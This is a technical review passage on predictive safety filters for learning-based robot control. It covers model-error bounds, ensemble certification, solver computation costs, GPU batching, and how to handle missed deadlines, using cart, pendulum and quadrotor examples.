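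The exact-model filter used a yes/no condition on each planned state and action to keep its plans inside a trusted region. For a learned model, Wabersich and Zeilinger compute the set of model errors that are plausible given the data, and require this set to fit inside an allowed set at each planned step. In the pendulum simulation, the allowed set is a disc of radius 0.02. The condition reduces to an upper bound on the model's standard deviation, which is about 0.008 at the start of the plan for a probability level of 0.95. This adds one inequality per predicted variable and step. Raising the probability level tightens the bound without adding computation.

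Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, start from a rough known model and learn its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every state and action. At each step they plan two paths that share the first action: one pursues the task, and the other leads back to a safe region under pessimistic assumptions about the error. Planning both together addresses a problem they see with separate filters, which is that a learner that ignores the filter may keep pushing against the limits and oscillate. However, the optimiser then has to find two plans, and each standard deviation depends on all the data collected so far.

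Koller and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the true error always stays within a certain number of standard deviations of the estimate. This holds if the unknown error function is smooth enough, in a precise sense, and a bound on its complexity is known beforehand. They acknowledge that no such assurance is possible for arbitrary functions.

Many probabilistic controllers guarantee that each step is safe with, say, 95 per cent probability. If the steps were independent, a run of 120 would stay safe with a probability of only 0.2 per cent. Koller and colleagues instead bound the probability of any violation, however long the system runs.

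Wabersich and Zeilinger use the same strict definition. In their proof, the only uncertainty is whether the model's real errors stay inside the plausible sets. If they do, the limits hold with certainty. A level of 0.95 is a probability over all the machines that the data leave possible, weighted by their plausibility. It doesn't mean that 5 in 100 runs on one machine may fail, because that machine has a single set of physical parameters.

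### A pendulum and a quadrotor

Wabersich and Zeilinger tried the filter on two simulated learning tasks:

| | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | swing up from hanging | fly from 3.5 m down to 0.2 m |
| Limits | overshoot the top by at most 10 degrees | stay above 0.175 m, vertical speed at most 1 m/s |
| Data for the first model | 10 points near the hanging position | 100 random step inputs at a safe height |
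| Horizon N | 50 | 20 |
| Probability level | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Learning episodes | 120 | 240 |

Without the filter, the pendulum learned to swing up after some episodes but broke its limits substantially on the way. Wabersich and Zeilinger plot these violations but do not count them. With the filter and only ten data points, the pendulum moved cautiously. The model took in new data after every episode and had 18,000 points by the end. In a second experiment that started with all 18,000 points, the filter allowed a complete swing-up. The certified region thus grew with the data, without anyone redesigning the filter.

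Without the filter, the quadrotor touched the ground in a significant number of episodes and also exceeded its vertical speed limit. The paper again gives no count. With the filter, it stayed within all limits in all 240 episodes. The learner received a large penalty whenever the filter changed an action, and the final policy flew the whole path without any corrections.

The quadrotor result is the stronger of the two because the filter's model really was wrong. It had 10 state variables and came from a regression on flight data, while the physics simulator simulated the full vehicle with 12. But all 240 episodes used the same simulated vehicle, so they count as only one sample of the possible vehicles and can't show whether the level of 0.9 is right.

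The margins in both simulations came from trial and error. The theorem guarantees only that small enough values exist, and Wabersich and Zeilinger concede that its exact bounds may be hard to compute. They propose an offline check that draws many possible machines from the model's probability distribution, simulates each with the filter, and counts the safe runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the share of safe ones to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. However, the check covers only a finite task and one learning policy, so it loses part of the filter's main attraction, which was that the source of the proposals did not matter.

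### Five networks instead of one

Neural networks can model dynamics that a regression on a few hand-picked terms cannot capture, but they can make wrong predictions with high confidence where they have no training data. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) trains five networks on the same data and computes a tube for each. An action passes only if a single plan keeps all five tubes within the limits and brings them all into the terminal set. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the filter becomes stricter there. Computation per query grows in proportion to the number of networks.

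Gronauer and colleagues tested this in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone. Training started with 8,000 samples from a simple safe controller, which is under three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second. Their method broke the limits far less often than five reinforcement learning methods that only encourage safety, although one of these did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20 per cent off, further cut violations by a factor of about ten. The total then came to zero for the pendulum and nearly zero for the drone. They show the other totals only as curves. The cart with the pole remained difficult because it starts in an unstable position, from which the learner quickly reaches states that the controller can't yet stabilise.

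Any violation means that an assumption of the proof failed, probably one of two. The first is that the real path stays inside the tubes or between them, which nobody can ensure for networks in unfamiliar states. The second is that the terminal set is safe. Gronauer and colleagues estimate this set as the convex hull (the smallest enclosing convex region) of all visited states in which the filter found a plan. They describe the result as an outer approximation, so it may include unsafe states, and a plan that ends in one of those is a false acceptance. As a precaution, they use an older, usually smaller version of the set. Lengthening this delay reduced violations in the pendulum task but also reduced reward. Longer horizons led to more violations on average in that task, presumably because network errors build up along the plan.

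The filter also sometimes found no plan, in at most 2 per cent of time steps on most tasks but in about 39 per cent in the worst case on the arm. When this happened, it followed its previous plan, and after N failures in a row it replaced the limits with penalties for exceeding them.

### A route back after the plan has failed

Penalties of this kind ensure that the optimiser always returns something, but they do not ensure that the system ever gets back within its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, supply that missing guarantee. Their filter solves two problems at every step:

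1. Find the plan that exceeds the limits as little as possible. The measure is the sum of the excesses at all planned steps, with a large extra weight on missing the terminal set.
2. Relax the limits by exactly these amounts, and solve the usual filter problem.

The filter never relaxes the action limits. If solving the first problem yields a plan with no excess, the second is an ordinary filter problem.

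With a penalty on the excess alone, the plan's total excess might carry over each time the plan moves forward one step and never shrink. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the state limits slightly more at each planned step. An excess predicted for step i+1 then becomes a smaller excess at step i, where the limit is slightly looser.

The end of the plan needs its own mechanism, so they use a control barrier function. It assigns each state a number that is zero or negative in the terminal set, and in a wider region around that set, some permitted action always lowers the number. They then prove that the smallest achievable total excess is also a control barrier function, for a larger safe set. From any state where this total is below a known threshold, the system converges back to the states in which a plan without excess exists.

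The proof assumes that the model is right again once the disturbance has passed, and it doesn't bound how long the system takes to return to the target. The tightened limits also make the target slightly smaller than the set that the original filter could certify. The extra optimisation depends only on the state, so it can run while the learning controller computes its proposal. Its value also changes continuously with the state, which makes it well suited to approximation by a neural network.

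When the cart with worn brakes is 0.767 m from the wall and moving at 1.77 m/s, the smallest excess over the limit that the optimiser can find is about 1.7 cm before any tightening. The softened filter brakes fully, as the old backup plan would have, but the cart still hits the wall at 0.6 m/s because the limit is at the wall itself. The method becomes useful if the designer sets the limit 20 cm in front of the wall. The cart then overshoots the limit by about 10 cm, stops short of the wall and backs out.

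### The model and the machine

All these methods are open to the same objection. Their proofs assume a bound on the model's error, but the real cart may not stay within that bound. If assuming an exact model was too much, then assuming an exact bound on its error also needs to be justified.

Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, accept that a formal guarantee holds only as long as the model is valid, and add that most robust controllers take the set of possible disturbances as given. Estimating this set from data doesn't solve the problem, because the next measurement may fall outside everything seen before. Some designers enlarge the estimated set by a safety factor, but nobody knows what factor would always be large enough without making the filter too cautious.

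They respond by continuing to test the bound. Before operation, they fit a linear model together with the smallest disturbance set that explains every training measurement. In the simplest version, the disturbance set is a box, and a single linear program finds both the model and the box. They use these to compute a backup controller and a safe set. During operation, they check each new measurement against the model. If a measurement contradicts it, the guarantee lapses until they have updated the model, the backup controller and the safe set. They do this as fast as they can, and their safety argument allows for the time it takes.

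Assuming a bound on the model's error is an improvement on assuming an exact model, because the machine can check the bound against measurements ten times a second. These checks can refute the bound but can't prove it, and they help only if an excessive error shows up while there is still room to act on it.

Suppose the cart's training data contain only gentle braking, up to 1 m/s², which the worn brakes can still deliver. The model then fits all the data. The first full braking slows the cart by 0.18 m/s instead of 0.2, and this single measurement exposes the fault. But if it comes after the certified action of −0.5, the cart has 0.767 m left before the wall and needs 0.87 m to stop. If the cart had braked hard once earlier on an open stretch of track, the same measurement would have shrunk the safe set in time. Training data for this filter should therefore include full braking, done far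 from the wall and repeated as the brakes wear.

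## What one query costs to compute

### From a query to a quadratic program

For the cart with N = 11, a plan has 11 actions and 11 later states. Each state has two numbers, so the solver has 33 unknowns. The update formulas give 22 equations, and the terminal set adds one more because the final speed must be zero. The limits give 33 inequalities, two for each action and one for each distance. All these conditions are linear, meaning they only multiply unknowns by fixed numbers and add the results.

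A problem with linear conditions is a linear program if the score is also linear, and a quadratic program (QP) if the score contains squares. The yes/no query has no score and counts as a linear program. The filter solves a QP if it minimises (u − p(0))², which for the cart gives the same answer as minimising |u − p(0)|. Both problems are convex, so the average of any two permitted plans is also permitted. A solver can therefore keep improving its guess without getting stuck before it reaches a solution.

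Most vehicles and robots have nonlinear dynamics. The usual way to handle these is sequential quadratic programming (SQP), which Hose, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use in *WarpMPC*. SQP starts from a guess of the whole plan, replaces the dynamics and limits with linear approximations around that guess, and solves the resulting QP for a correction. It then applies all or part of the correction and repeats, so one nonlinear query requires solving several QPs. Wabersich and Zeilinger (for their pendulum) and Jun and Joa instead used IPOPT, a general solver that applies interior-point iterations directly to the nonlinear problem and updates the linear approximation at each iteration.

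### One interior-point iteration

An interior-point solver keeps a margin between its guess and every constraint, and shrinks this margin gradually. For each constraint, it adds a penalty of −μ·ln(margin) to the objective it minimizes, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero.

At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, the cart's first action can be at most −0.5. If the learning controller proposes 0 and we ignore all other limits, the solver has to minimise

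a²/2 − μ·ln(−0.5 − a)

The slope of this expression is zero where a² + 0.5a − μ = 0. The solution is a = −1.28 for μ = 1, −0.65 for μ = 0.1, −0.52 for μ = 0.01 and −0.502 for μ = 0.001, so the solver approaches the right answer from the safe side as μ shrinks.

A practical solver doesn't find the exact minimum for each μ. It takes one step, adjusts μ and takes the next. It also keeps a multiplier for every limit, a number that measures how much the limit is holding back the score. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *CuPIQP*, write out an iteration of this kind:

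1. Compute how far the current guess is from meeting the equations, the limits and the conditions for a minimum.
2. Approximate these conditions with linear equations, and factorise their matrix. This means splitting it into simple factors, after which each solution takes little work.
3. Solve for a trial step with μ = 0, aiming straight at the answer.
4. Work out how far the trial step can go before some limit loses 99.5 per cent of its room. If the step can go far, choose a small μ for this iteration, and otherwise a larger one.
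5. Solve again with this μ and a correction for the error of the linear approximation. The factors from step 2 still serve.
6. Move along the new step, again using up at most 99.5 per cent of any limit's room. Stop if the remaining errors are below a tolerance.

Step 2 usually dominates the cost.

### One active-set iteration

An active-set solver relies on the fact that only some limits matter in the end. If it knew which ones, it could treat them as equations, ignore the rest and solve a single linear system. Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026) describe the search in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*:

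1. Guess a working set, the limits that the plan will meet exactly. It may be empty.
2. Solve the linear system in which these limits are equations.
3. Check whether the solution breaks a limit outside the working set, and whether any limit inside it has a negative multiplier, a sign that the plan would do better without it.
4. If neither happens, stop. Otherwise add or remove a limit and go back to step 2.

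For the cart, which has a single limit, the solver starts with an empty working set and finds a = 0, which violates the limit. It then adds the limit to the working set, finds a = −0.5 with a positive multiplier, and stops.

The full problem takes longer. In the filtered plan for this state, ten of the 33 inequalities hold with equality, nine of them braking limits and the tenth the limit on final distance. A solver that starts with no inequalities treated as equalities, and adds or removes one at a time, needs at least ten changes to reach this plan.

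The amount of computation therefore depends on how many limits the plan reaches, which can be hard to guess from the task. Wikner and colleagues flew a 29-gram quadcopter through a figure of eight and a few simple steps sideways, up and back. The figure of eight was easier to compute because it reached none of the limits, even though it looks harder.

### Reusing one factorisation

A third family of solvers avoids most of the factorising. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) solves the linear system without enforcing the limits, then clips every limited quantity to its permitted range. It uses the difference between the two results to push the next solution towards the clipped one. Because the matrix stays the same, one factorisation can be reused for many iterations, as Hose and colleagues point out.

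The widely used solver OSQP works this way. TinyMPC, a 2024 solver for microcontrollers, computes the necessary matrices in advance so that the device never has to factorise one. Hose and colleagues say that ADMM quickly reaches sufficient accuracy for control. A safety certificate needs more care, because a plan that is only roughly within the limits may end slightly inside the wall.

### How the work grows

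Elimination solves k linear equations with k unknowns by removing one unknown at a time. Each removal changes up to k² entries of the matrix, so solving the system takes on the order of k³ operations.

A plan with N steps, n state variables and m actions has about N(n+m) unknowns, but the dynamics connect each step only to its neighbours. The speed at step 7 appears in equations with steps 6 and 8 and in no others. In the examples of Hose and colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent of the matrix entries differ from zero. A solver that exploits this structure handles one block of n+m unknowns after another, at a cost of about

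N(n+m)³

Alternatively, the solver can first eliminate the states. The cart's speed after three steps, for example, is the initial speed plus 0.1 times the sum of the first three actions. Only Nm unknowns remain in this condensed form, but each later state depends on all earlier actions, and the matrix is full. The cost is then about

(Nm)³

Wabersich and Zeilinger's quadrotor model has n = 10 and m = 3, which gives:

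| Horizon N | Step by step, N(n+m)³ | Condensed, (Nm)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,985 | 3,375 |
| 10 | 21,970 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 43,940 | 216,000 |
| 40 | 87,880 | 1,728,000 |

The two amounts of computation are equal at a horizon of about nine steps. Doubling the horizon doubles the first and multiplies the second by eight.

These are rough operation counts for one factorisation, and they must be multiplied by the number of iterations. They overstate the work a good active-set solver does, because it updates its factors when one limit changes instead of starting again. An ADMM iteration solves with existing factors, which takes about N(n+m)² operations, or 3,380 at N = 20, so thirteen iterations take as much work as one factorisation.

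Measurements show the same pattern. In *AccelMPC* (2026), a study of very small drones, TinyMPC's solution time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. *Lightweight Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous Attitude Synchronization* (2026) compares solvers on a Teensy 4.1, a small microcontroller board. The active-set solver DAQP did best for horizons up to 20 steps, and beyond that only OSQP still ran, up to 30 steps. Fast memory was the limit, and the amount OSQP's sparser formulation needs grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

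### What makes one query harder than another

Two queries with the same n, m and N can take very different amounts of time to compute, often because of obstacles. In Jun and Joa's parking problem, the car must be beyond at least one of the four sides of each rectangular obstacle at every planned step. This either-or condition makes the problem non-convex. With a single candidate manoeuvre, their filter took 74 ms on average (standard deviation 7 ms) in layouts with a blocking wall and 128 ms (standard deviation 51 ms) in open layouts, where the obstacles were arranged differently.

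Robust margins add little computation or a lot, depending on their form. The fixed schedule from the previous section adds no unknowns. If the optimiser also has to compute the shape of a tube, an ellipsoid in ten dimensions adds 55 numbers to each step. Each block then has 68 unknowns instead of 13, and the work rises from 44,000 units to 6.3 million. A solver that handles the shape separately can avoid much of this increase.

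Simulating the dynamics more accurately also takes longer. In *NMPCM* (2025), which runs nonlinear MPC on a Teensy 4.1 board, dividing each step into more integration steps increased the solution time but did not change memory use. With five integration steps, the board could solve problems with a horizon of up to 18.

Consecutive queries are very similar, so a solver can save time with a warm start, which begins the search from the previous plan, shifted by one step as in the proof of recursive feasibility. Lv, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,828 recorded states in *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking*. The warm start reduced the average number of iterations from 6.7 to 4.9 and the time from 0.22 to 0.09 ms. The time fell by a larger proportion because each iteration of their method does more work than the one before.

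A safety oracle may benefit less from warm-starting, because the previous plan is a poor guess for the next one if the learning controller proposes hard braking after a series of accelerations, or explores at random. Interior-point methods are also difficult to warm-start, as Hose and colleagues note. The old plan lies right against its constraints, where these methods can take only very small steps.

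The solver's settings also affect the time. ADMM has a parameter that weighs agreement with the limits against the score. *Robust and Efficient Embedded Convex Optimization through First-Order Adaptive Caching* (2025) compares a fixed value with one that adapts as the solver runs, on 100 random systems with 12 states and 4 actions. On a Teensy 4.1, adapting the value reduced the mean time from 23.5 to 12.5 ms. The slow cases, which matter most for a deadline, improved much less, with the 95th percentile falling from 35.2 to 29.3 ms.

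### Finding a plan and checking one

Finding a plan takes all this work, but checking a given plan only requires simulating it and comparing the result with the limits. For a linear model with ten states and three actions, one simulated step takes 10 × 13 = 130 multiplications, so 20 steps take 2,600. Ten interior-point iterations take about 440,000 units, roughly 170 times as much.

This difference explains why Bastani's shield, which simulates one known policy and never searches, takes so little computation. It also means that the safety argument doesn't depend on the solver working correctly. A separate, much simpler program can simulate the proposed action and the backup actions, and issue the certificate if the plan passes. If it does, it doesn't matter whether the solver had finished, used a loose tolerance or had a bug. For the cart, the check applies the two update formulas 11 times.

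The check is useful even with an accurate solver, because solvers satisfy equations only up to a tolerance. Wikner and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.0001 for DAQP. The states in the solver's answer may therefore differ slightly from the states its actions would produce, and the limits apply to the states the actions would produce. The designer can tighten the solver's limits slightly so that good plans don't narrowly fail the check.

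### When the solver finds nothing

A plan that passes the check proves that a plan exists. A failed search proves less, and how much less depends on the problem.

In a convex problem, a solver can prove a "no" by showing that the constraints contradict each other. For the cart at 2 m/s with N = 9, adding up the nine braking limits gives a final speed of at least 0.2 m/s, but the terminal set requires zero. Anyone can check the "no" by repeating this sum.

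In a non-convex problem, the solver follows the local slope and can fail even when a solution exists. Suppose a post blocks sideways positions y from −1 to 1 m in a corridor that spans −3 to 0.9 m. The robot can pass only on the left, where the gap is two metres wide. If the solver starts from y = 0.3, the nearest way out of the post is to the right, so the linear approximation requires y ≥ 1, which contradicts the corridor's limit of 0.9. The solver correctly finds that this QP has no solution and reports a failure. Starting from y = −0.3, it would have found the left gap at once.

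The linear approximation did contain a contradiction, but the original problem might not. Jun and Joa therefore say that all their results are local solutions. To prove that no plan exists, a solver would have to rule out every way round every obstacle. With one rectangular obstacle and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to choose a side at each step. Good algorithms can discard most of them in large groups, but rarely within a tenth of a second.

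A solver can also run out of iterations or time, even on a convex problem. The log of a safety filter should therefore distinguish between proven infeasibility, a local failure and an interrupted search. Gronauer and colleagues report that their filter found no plan in up to 39 per cent of time steps on one task, but a plan may well have existed in some of those steps.

All three outcomes have the same effect on safety, because in each case the filter falls back on its stored plan. A missed plan causes a false rejection, never a false acceptance. But many missed plans make the learning controller look more dangerous than it is. The obvious remedy is to try several starting guesses, such as one on each side of the post, but each guess requires another search.

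### Measured times

The following times are from 2026. Acados is a software package for fast MPC, here running SQP. The QP solvers it can use include HPIPM, an interior-point method, and qpOASES, an active-set method.

| Source | System | N | Solver and processor | Mean (ms) | Slowest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | quadrotor, 6 states, 3 actions | 20 | acados with HPIPM, Jetson Orin NX | 1.80 | 15.0 |
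| Lv and colleagues | same | 20 | acados with qpOASES, same | 1.73 | 17.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | same | 20 | their own solver, same | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| Wikner and colleagues | quadcopter, 12 states, 4 actions | 15 | DAQP, STM32F405 microcontroller | – | 1.4 |
| Jun and Joa | parking car, 4 states, 2 actions | 20 | IPOPT, Core i9-14900KS desktop | 80 to 81 | – |

Lv and colleagues measured their solution times in flight on a small onboard computer. They give a horizon of N = 20 for their simulations and mention no other for the flights. With both versions of acados, the slowest solution took eight to ten times as long as the average one. The number of SQP iterations explains only part of this difference, since it averaged 2.4 and never exceeded 5. In simulation the slowest solution took only about two and a half times as long as the average, so other programs on the onboard computer were probably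 competing for the processor. The timing statistics are averages over ten flights, so the longest single solution may have taken longer than the table shows.

Their problem is also easier than a safety query. It has no limits on states or actions, so the two QP solvers had no inequality constraints to handle.

The STM32F405 microcontroller runs at 168 MHz, and the quadcopter needs a new action every 2 ms. By the formulas above, one condensed factorisation for this problem would take 216,000 units, yet DAQP answered within 1.4 ms even in the slowest case that Wikner and colleagues measured. That figure covers states close to those of a recorded flight, and the problem has limits only on the actions and no terminal set. When they made the controller more aggressive, DAQP began to miss the 2 ms deadline. In another test, random sampling of more than a million states missed DAQP's slowest cases,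 so a measured maximum is weaker than a proven bound.

They also ran TinyMPC on the same chip, and DAQP was faster on every problem they compared. *AccelMPC* reports that TinyMPC takes 52.3 µs per iteration and horizon step on this type of processor. At N = 15, one iteration would take 0.78 ms, so only two would fit into 2 ms. The same study cuts the time per iteration and horizon step to about 3.3 µs by running the calculation on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can configure for one task.

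Jun and Joa's filter is the only real safety filter in the table, and by far the slowest. Its problem has six unknowns per step, or 4,320 units by the first formula, but the filter takes about 80 ms of the 100 ms sampling period on a fast desktop processor. It is probably this slow mainly because the obstacles make the problem non-convex, IPOPT is a general-purpose solver, and the measured time includes simulating four learned policies over the horizon. The computer was also running eight test scenarios at once. A variant that filtered each of the four manoeuvres separately took 237 ms in the blocked layouts and 351 ms in the open ones.

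In the spacecraft study, the same software ran about 40 times slower on the Teensy 4.1 than on an Intel i7. At that ratio, Jun and Joa's filter would need more than three seconds per query on the Teensy.

### Thousands of queries at once

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same operation on many numbers at once, so it can speed up a single query with a long horizon by working on many planned steps in parallel. In *CUDA MPC* (2026), a new GPU solver took 5.75 ms on a car-parking problem with N = 100, compared with 165.71 ms for acados. The next-fastest solver was only 1.4 times slower than the new one.

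A GPU can also solve many separate problems together. Safety queries suit this because the model, limits and horizon stay the same, and only the measured state and proposed action change. The matrices in a batch therefore all have the same pattern of zeros, so the solver can work out the order of its operations once for the whole batch.

Song and colleagues solve batches of up to 16,384 quadratic programs (QPs). Each problem has its own step lengths and is reported as solved or infeasible separately, so one infeasible problem doesn't prevent the others from being solved. The solver stops updating a problem once it is finished, but the batch still takes as long as its slowest problem. They report that their solver is up to 4.26 times as fast as a comparable one on eight processor cores, which is useful but modest for a chip with thousands of arithmetic units.

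Hose and colleagues run their solver on batches of 10,000 to more than 100,000 nonlinear problems. Its speed ranges from 8,000 SQP iterations per second on demanding systems, such as a humanoid robot, to 250,000 on the easiest benchmark. The solver runs a fixed number of ADMM iterations on each QP, whether or not the solution has converged, so a safety oracle built on it would have to check every plan afterwards.

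A high rate across a batch does not mean that any one answer arrives soon. At 250,000 iterations per second, one iteration on each of 100,000 problems takes 0.4 s, and none of the plans is ready before then. The cart needs its next action after 0.1 s. Very large batches therefore suit training in simulation and computing answers in advance. *GATO* (2025) presents a GPU solver for use on the machine itself, with batches of tens to a few hundred problems. A safety oracle could use such a batch to test many proposed actions in the same state, or to start the search for one plan from many guesses.

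## Deadlines and late answers

### Latency and the slowest query

Throughput, the number of answers per second, is the important measure for large batches of queries. During operation, the controller needs low latency, which is the time from measuring the state to applying the action computed from it. Latency includes the solver's computation time and the time taken to read the sensors, pass data between devices and deliver the command to the motor.

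Latency varies from query to query, and the figure that matters for a safety function is the worst case, the longest that any query can take, rather than the mean. If a controller sends 50 queries a second and 99 per cent of the answers arrive in time, it misses a deadline every two seconds on average. Even at one miss in a million queries, the average gap between misses is less than six hours. With an active-set solver, queries also tend to take longer when the system is close to danger, because the plan then runs into more limits and the solver needs more iterations.

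### How long a system can wait

The sampling period sets the deadline, and it depends on how fast the system moves. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a safety filter on an electric motor at Bosch. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one for a miniature race car at ETH Zurich. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, studied what late commands do to a simulated quadrotor. Their periods, with three others for comparison, are:

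| System | Sampling period (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Currents in a synchronous motor | 0.15 | Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues |
| 29-gram quadcopter | 2 | Wikner and colleagues |
| Miniature race car | 12.5 | *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* |
| Quadrotor (simulated) | 20 | Dao and colleagues |
| Steering of a car at 30 km/h (simulated) | 50 | Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues |
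| Parking car (simulated) | 100 | Jun and Joa |

Robot arms typically take a new command about every millisecond. In chemical plants, temperatures and levels change so slowly that a control period can last seconds or minutes. One machine can have several periods. As Dao and colleagues note, flight software usually controls a drone's attitude several hundred times a second and its position less often.

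### The cart, one step late

Suppose the cart is coasting at 2 m/s. At 1.35 m from the wall, the filter with N = 11 certified the action 0 and stored a backup plan of ten steps of full braking. The cart is now at 1.15 m, and the learning controller proposes to coast again. The right answer is −0.5, but the solver takes one step too long. The outcome depends on what the motor does in the meantime:

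| Action during the missing step | State afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the old action | 0.95 m, 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | hits the wall at 0.45 m/s |
| −2, from the stored plan | 0.96 m, 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | can stop 15 cm short |

The late answer is of little use in either case, because it certifies an action for a state the cart has already left. The controller must discard it or simulate the new plan from the cart's present state to check whether it still passes.

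### Predicting the state over the delay

If every query takes up to one period, the designer can plan for that. The controller predicts the state in which its answer will take effect,

x̂(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

where u(k) is the action already under way, and the oracle answers for x̂(k+1) instead of x(k). While the cart coasts from 1.35 m, the filter is already working on the state at 1.15 m, and −0.5 is ready when the cart gets there. The learning controller has to make its proposal one step earlier too.

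Prediction prevents the surprise, but the delay still costs distance. At a measured speed of 2 m/s, the cart normally needs 1.0 m. With a one-step delay, it needs enough room for the action under way as well:

| Action under way | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.00 m |
| 0 | 1.20 m |
| 2 | 1.42 m |

Each further step of coasting adds 0.2 m, so a five-step delay doubles the original distance.

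The method assumes a known upper limit on the latency, a record of the action under way and a model that stays accurate over the delay. If the real acceleration is 0.2 m/s² higher than predicted, then after five steps the cart is 2.5 cm closer to the wall and 0.1 m/s faster than the controller expects, and it needs about 13 cm more room.

Sampling can cause a delay even if the solver is instantaneous. Some safety filters do not override the learning controller until the system reaches the edge of the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. A system that is outside this set at one sampling instant may be inside it at the next. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, adds to the set every state from which the system could enter it within one sampling period, under the worst possible action and disturbance. For the cart at 2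 m/s, the switching distance would then be 1.42 m.

In simulation, a small robot drove at 0.3 m/s between four obstacles, steered by a controller that ignored them. Borquez ran it 100 times for each sampling period and each set:

| Sampling period (s) | Safe runs, original set | Safe runs, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 86 |

The enlarged set helps a great deal, but at least 14 runs in 100 still end in a collision, although the paper proves there should be none. The proof assumes that the safe controller can always keep the robot out of the original set once it takes over. That holds only if this controller can change its action continuously, but in the simulation it also acted only once per period. The 2 cm grid on which Borquez computed the sets may also contribute, since the median collision was less than 2 cm deep. More frequent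 control gave fewer safe runs, probably because a shorter period enlarges the set by less and so leaves less margin for such errors.

An oracle that checks a state together with a proposed action doesn't have this switching problem, because it computes the next state before the action starts.

### When a query overruns

Prediction compensates for the latency the designer expects. If a query takes longer, the controller needs a rule for choosing an action without the answer. A simple rule is to hold the last command, but Dao and colleagues show that this can work very badly.

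Dao and colleagues' quadrotor follows a target using linear MPC with 25 steps, and the target jumps by almost 3 m. They tested four variants of the controller, which differ in whether they know the target's path in advance and whether they model the motors' lag. If commands take effect immediately, all four complete the 20-second run. They then measured the computing time of each call and repeated the simulation with those delays. They dropped any command that took more than 20 ms to compute, and the quadrotor kept using the previous one.

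On a desktop computer, the two variants without advance knowledge of the path had median times of about 2 ms. But across all four variants, the 99th percentile ranged from 32 to 102 ms, and three of them lost control. In one case, 13 late commands out of 178 were enough to cause this. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, all four lost control, although the median call took only 10 to 20 per cent longer than on the desktop. The one variant that had kept control on the desktop missed about 1.5 per cent of its deadlines on both machines, but on the Raspberry Pi the misses came just after the jump.

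A predictive safety filter can do better by following its stored backup plan. At each consecutive overrun, it applies the next action of the plan, until the system is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over. The cart therefore stops in front of the wall even if the solver returns no further answers.

This rule depends on the same assumptions as the original certificate, including an accurate model and a wall that doesn't move. If the model is only approximate, the plan needs the margins for model error and any feedback correction they assume. The component that sends actions to the motor must also store the plan and run its own clock, because a solver stuck in a long search can't signal a missed deadline.

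Frequent missed deadlines also interfere with the task. On the desktop, the quadrotor's slowest variant missed 8.9 per cent of its deadlines. At that rate, the cart's filter would replace about one action in eleven with one from a backup plan, usually hard braking.

### Stopping the solver early

The controller can also interrupt the solver before the deadline and use the best plan so far. That plan need not be optimal, but it must meet every condition. ADMM and the active-set method described earlier may break limits until they finish, so interrupting them can leave the controller without a usable plan. A method that starts from a permitted plan and moves only to other permitted plans can stop at any time.

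With an exact model, the filter always has such a starting point in its stored plan, shifted by one step. For the cart at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, that plan is ten steps of −2 and one of 0, and it stops the cart 15 cm short of the wall. The best plan for a proposal of 0 starts with −0.5 and stops the cart exactly at the wall. Because the problem is convex, every weighted average of the two plans is also permitted. The plan halfway between them starts with −1.25 and stops the cart 7.5 cm short. Stopping the solver early therefore makes the cart brake harder than necessary but doesn't endanger it.

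The argument fails for non-convex problems. If one plan passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit the post. The argument is also of little use for an oracle that only answers yes or no, which has to reject the proposal if it runs out of time before finding a plan.

Dao and colleagues tested a cruder form of early stopping on the Raspberry Pi. They lowered the solver's iteration limit from 4,000 to 100 and used a simple stabilising controller whenever the result failed their acceptance test. No call then took longer than 8 ms, and all twelve repeated runs finished, with tracking errors within 3 mm of those in runs without delays. The stabilising controller supplied only 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of the commands. The missed deadlines had evidently come from a few very long searches, not a slow processor.

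With a limit of 400 iterations, one variant still lost control in two of three runs. Some calls in another variant took 64 to 68 ms, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the operating system, so limiting iterations does not strictly limit time. These results come from one simulated manoeuvre. Their stabilising controller also has no safety proof, so a safety filter should use the stored plan instead.

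### One iteration per step

For a nonlinear system, SQP solves several quadratic programs per query, while the real-time iteration scheme solves only one. The scheme shifts the previous plan by one step, linearises the dynamics around it, solves the quadratic program and applies the first action. In the next period, it repeats these steps from the updated plan with a new measurement. Much of the preparation can happen before the measurement arrives, which further shortens the delay between measuring and acting.

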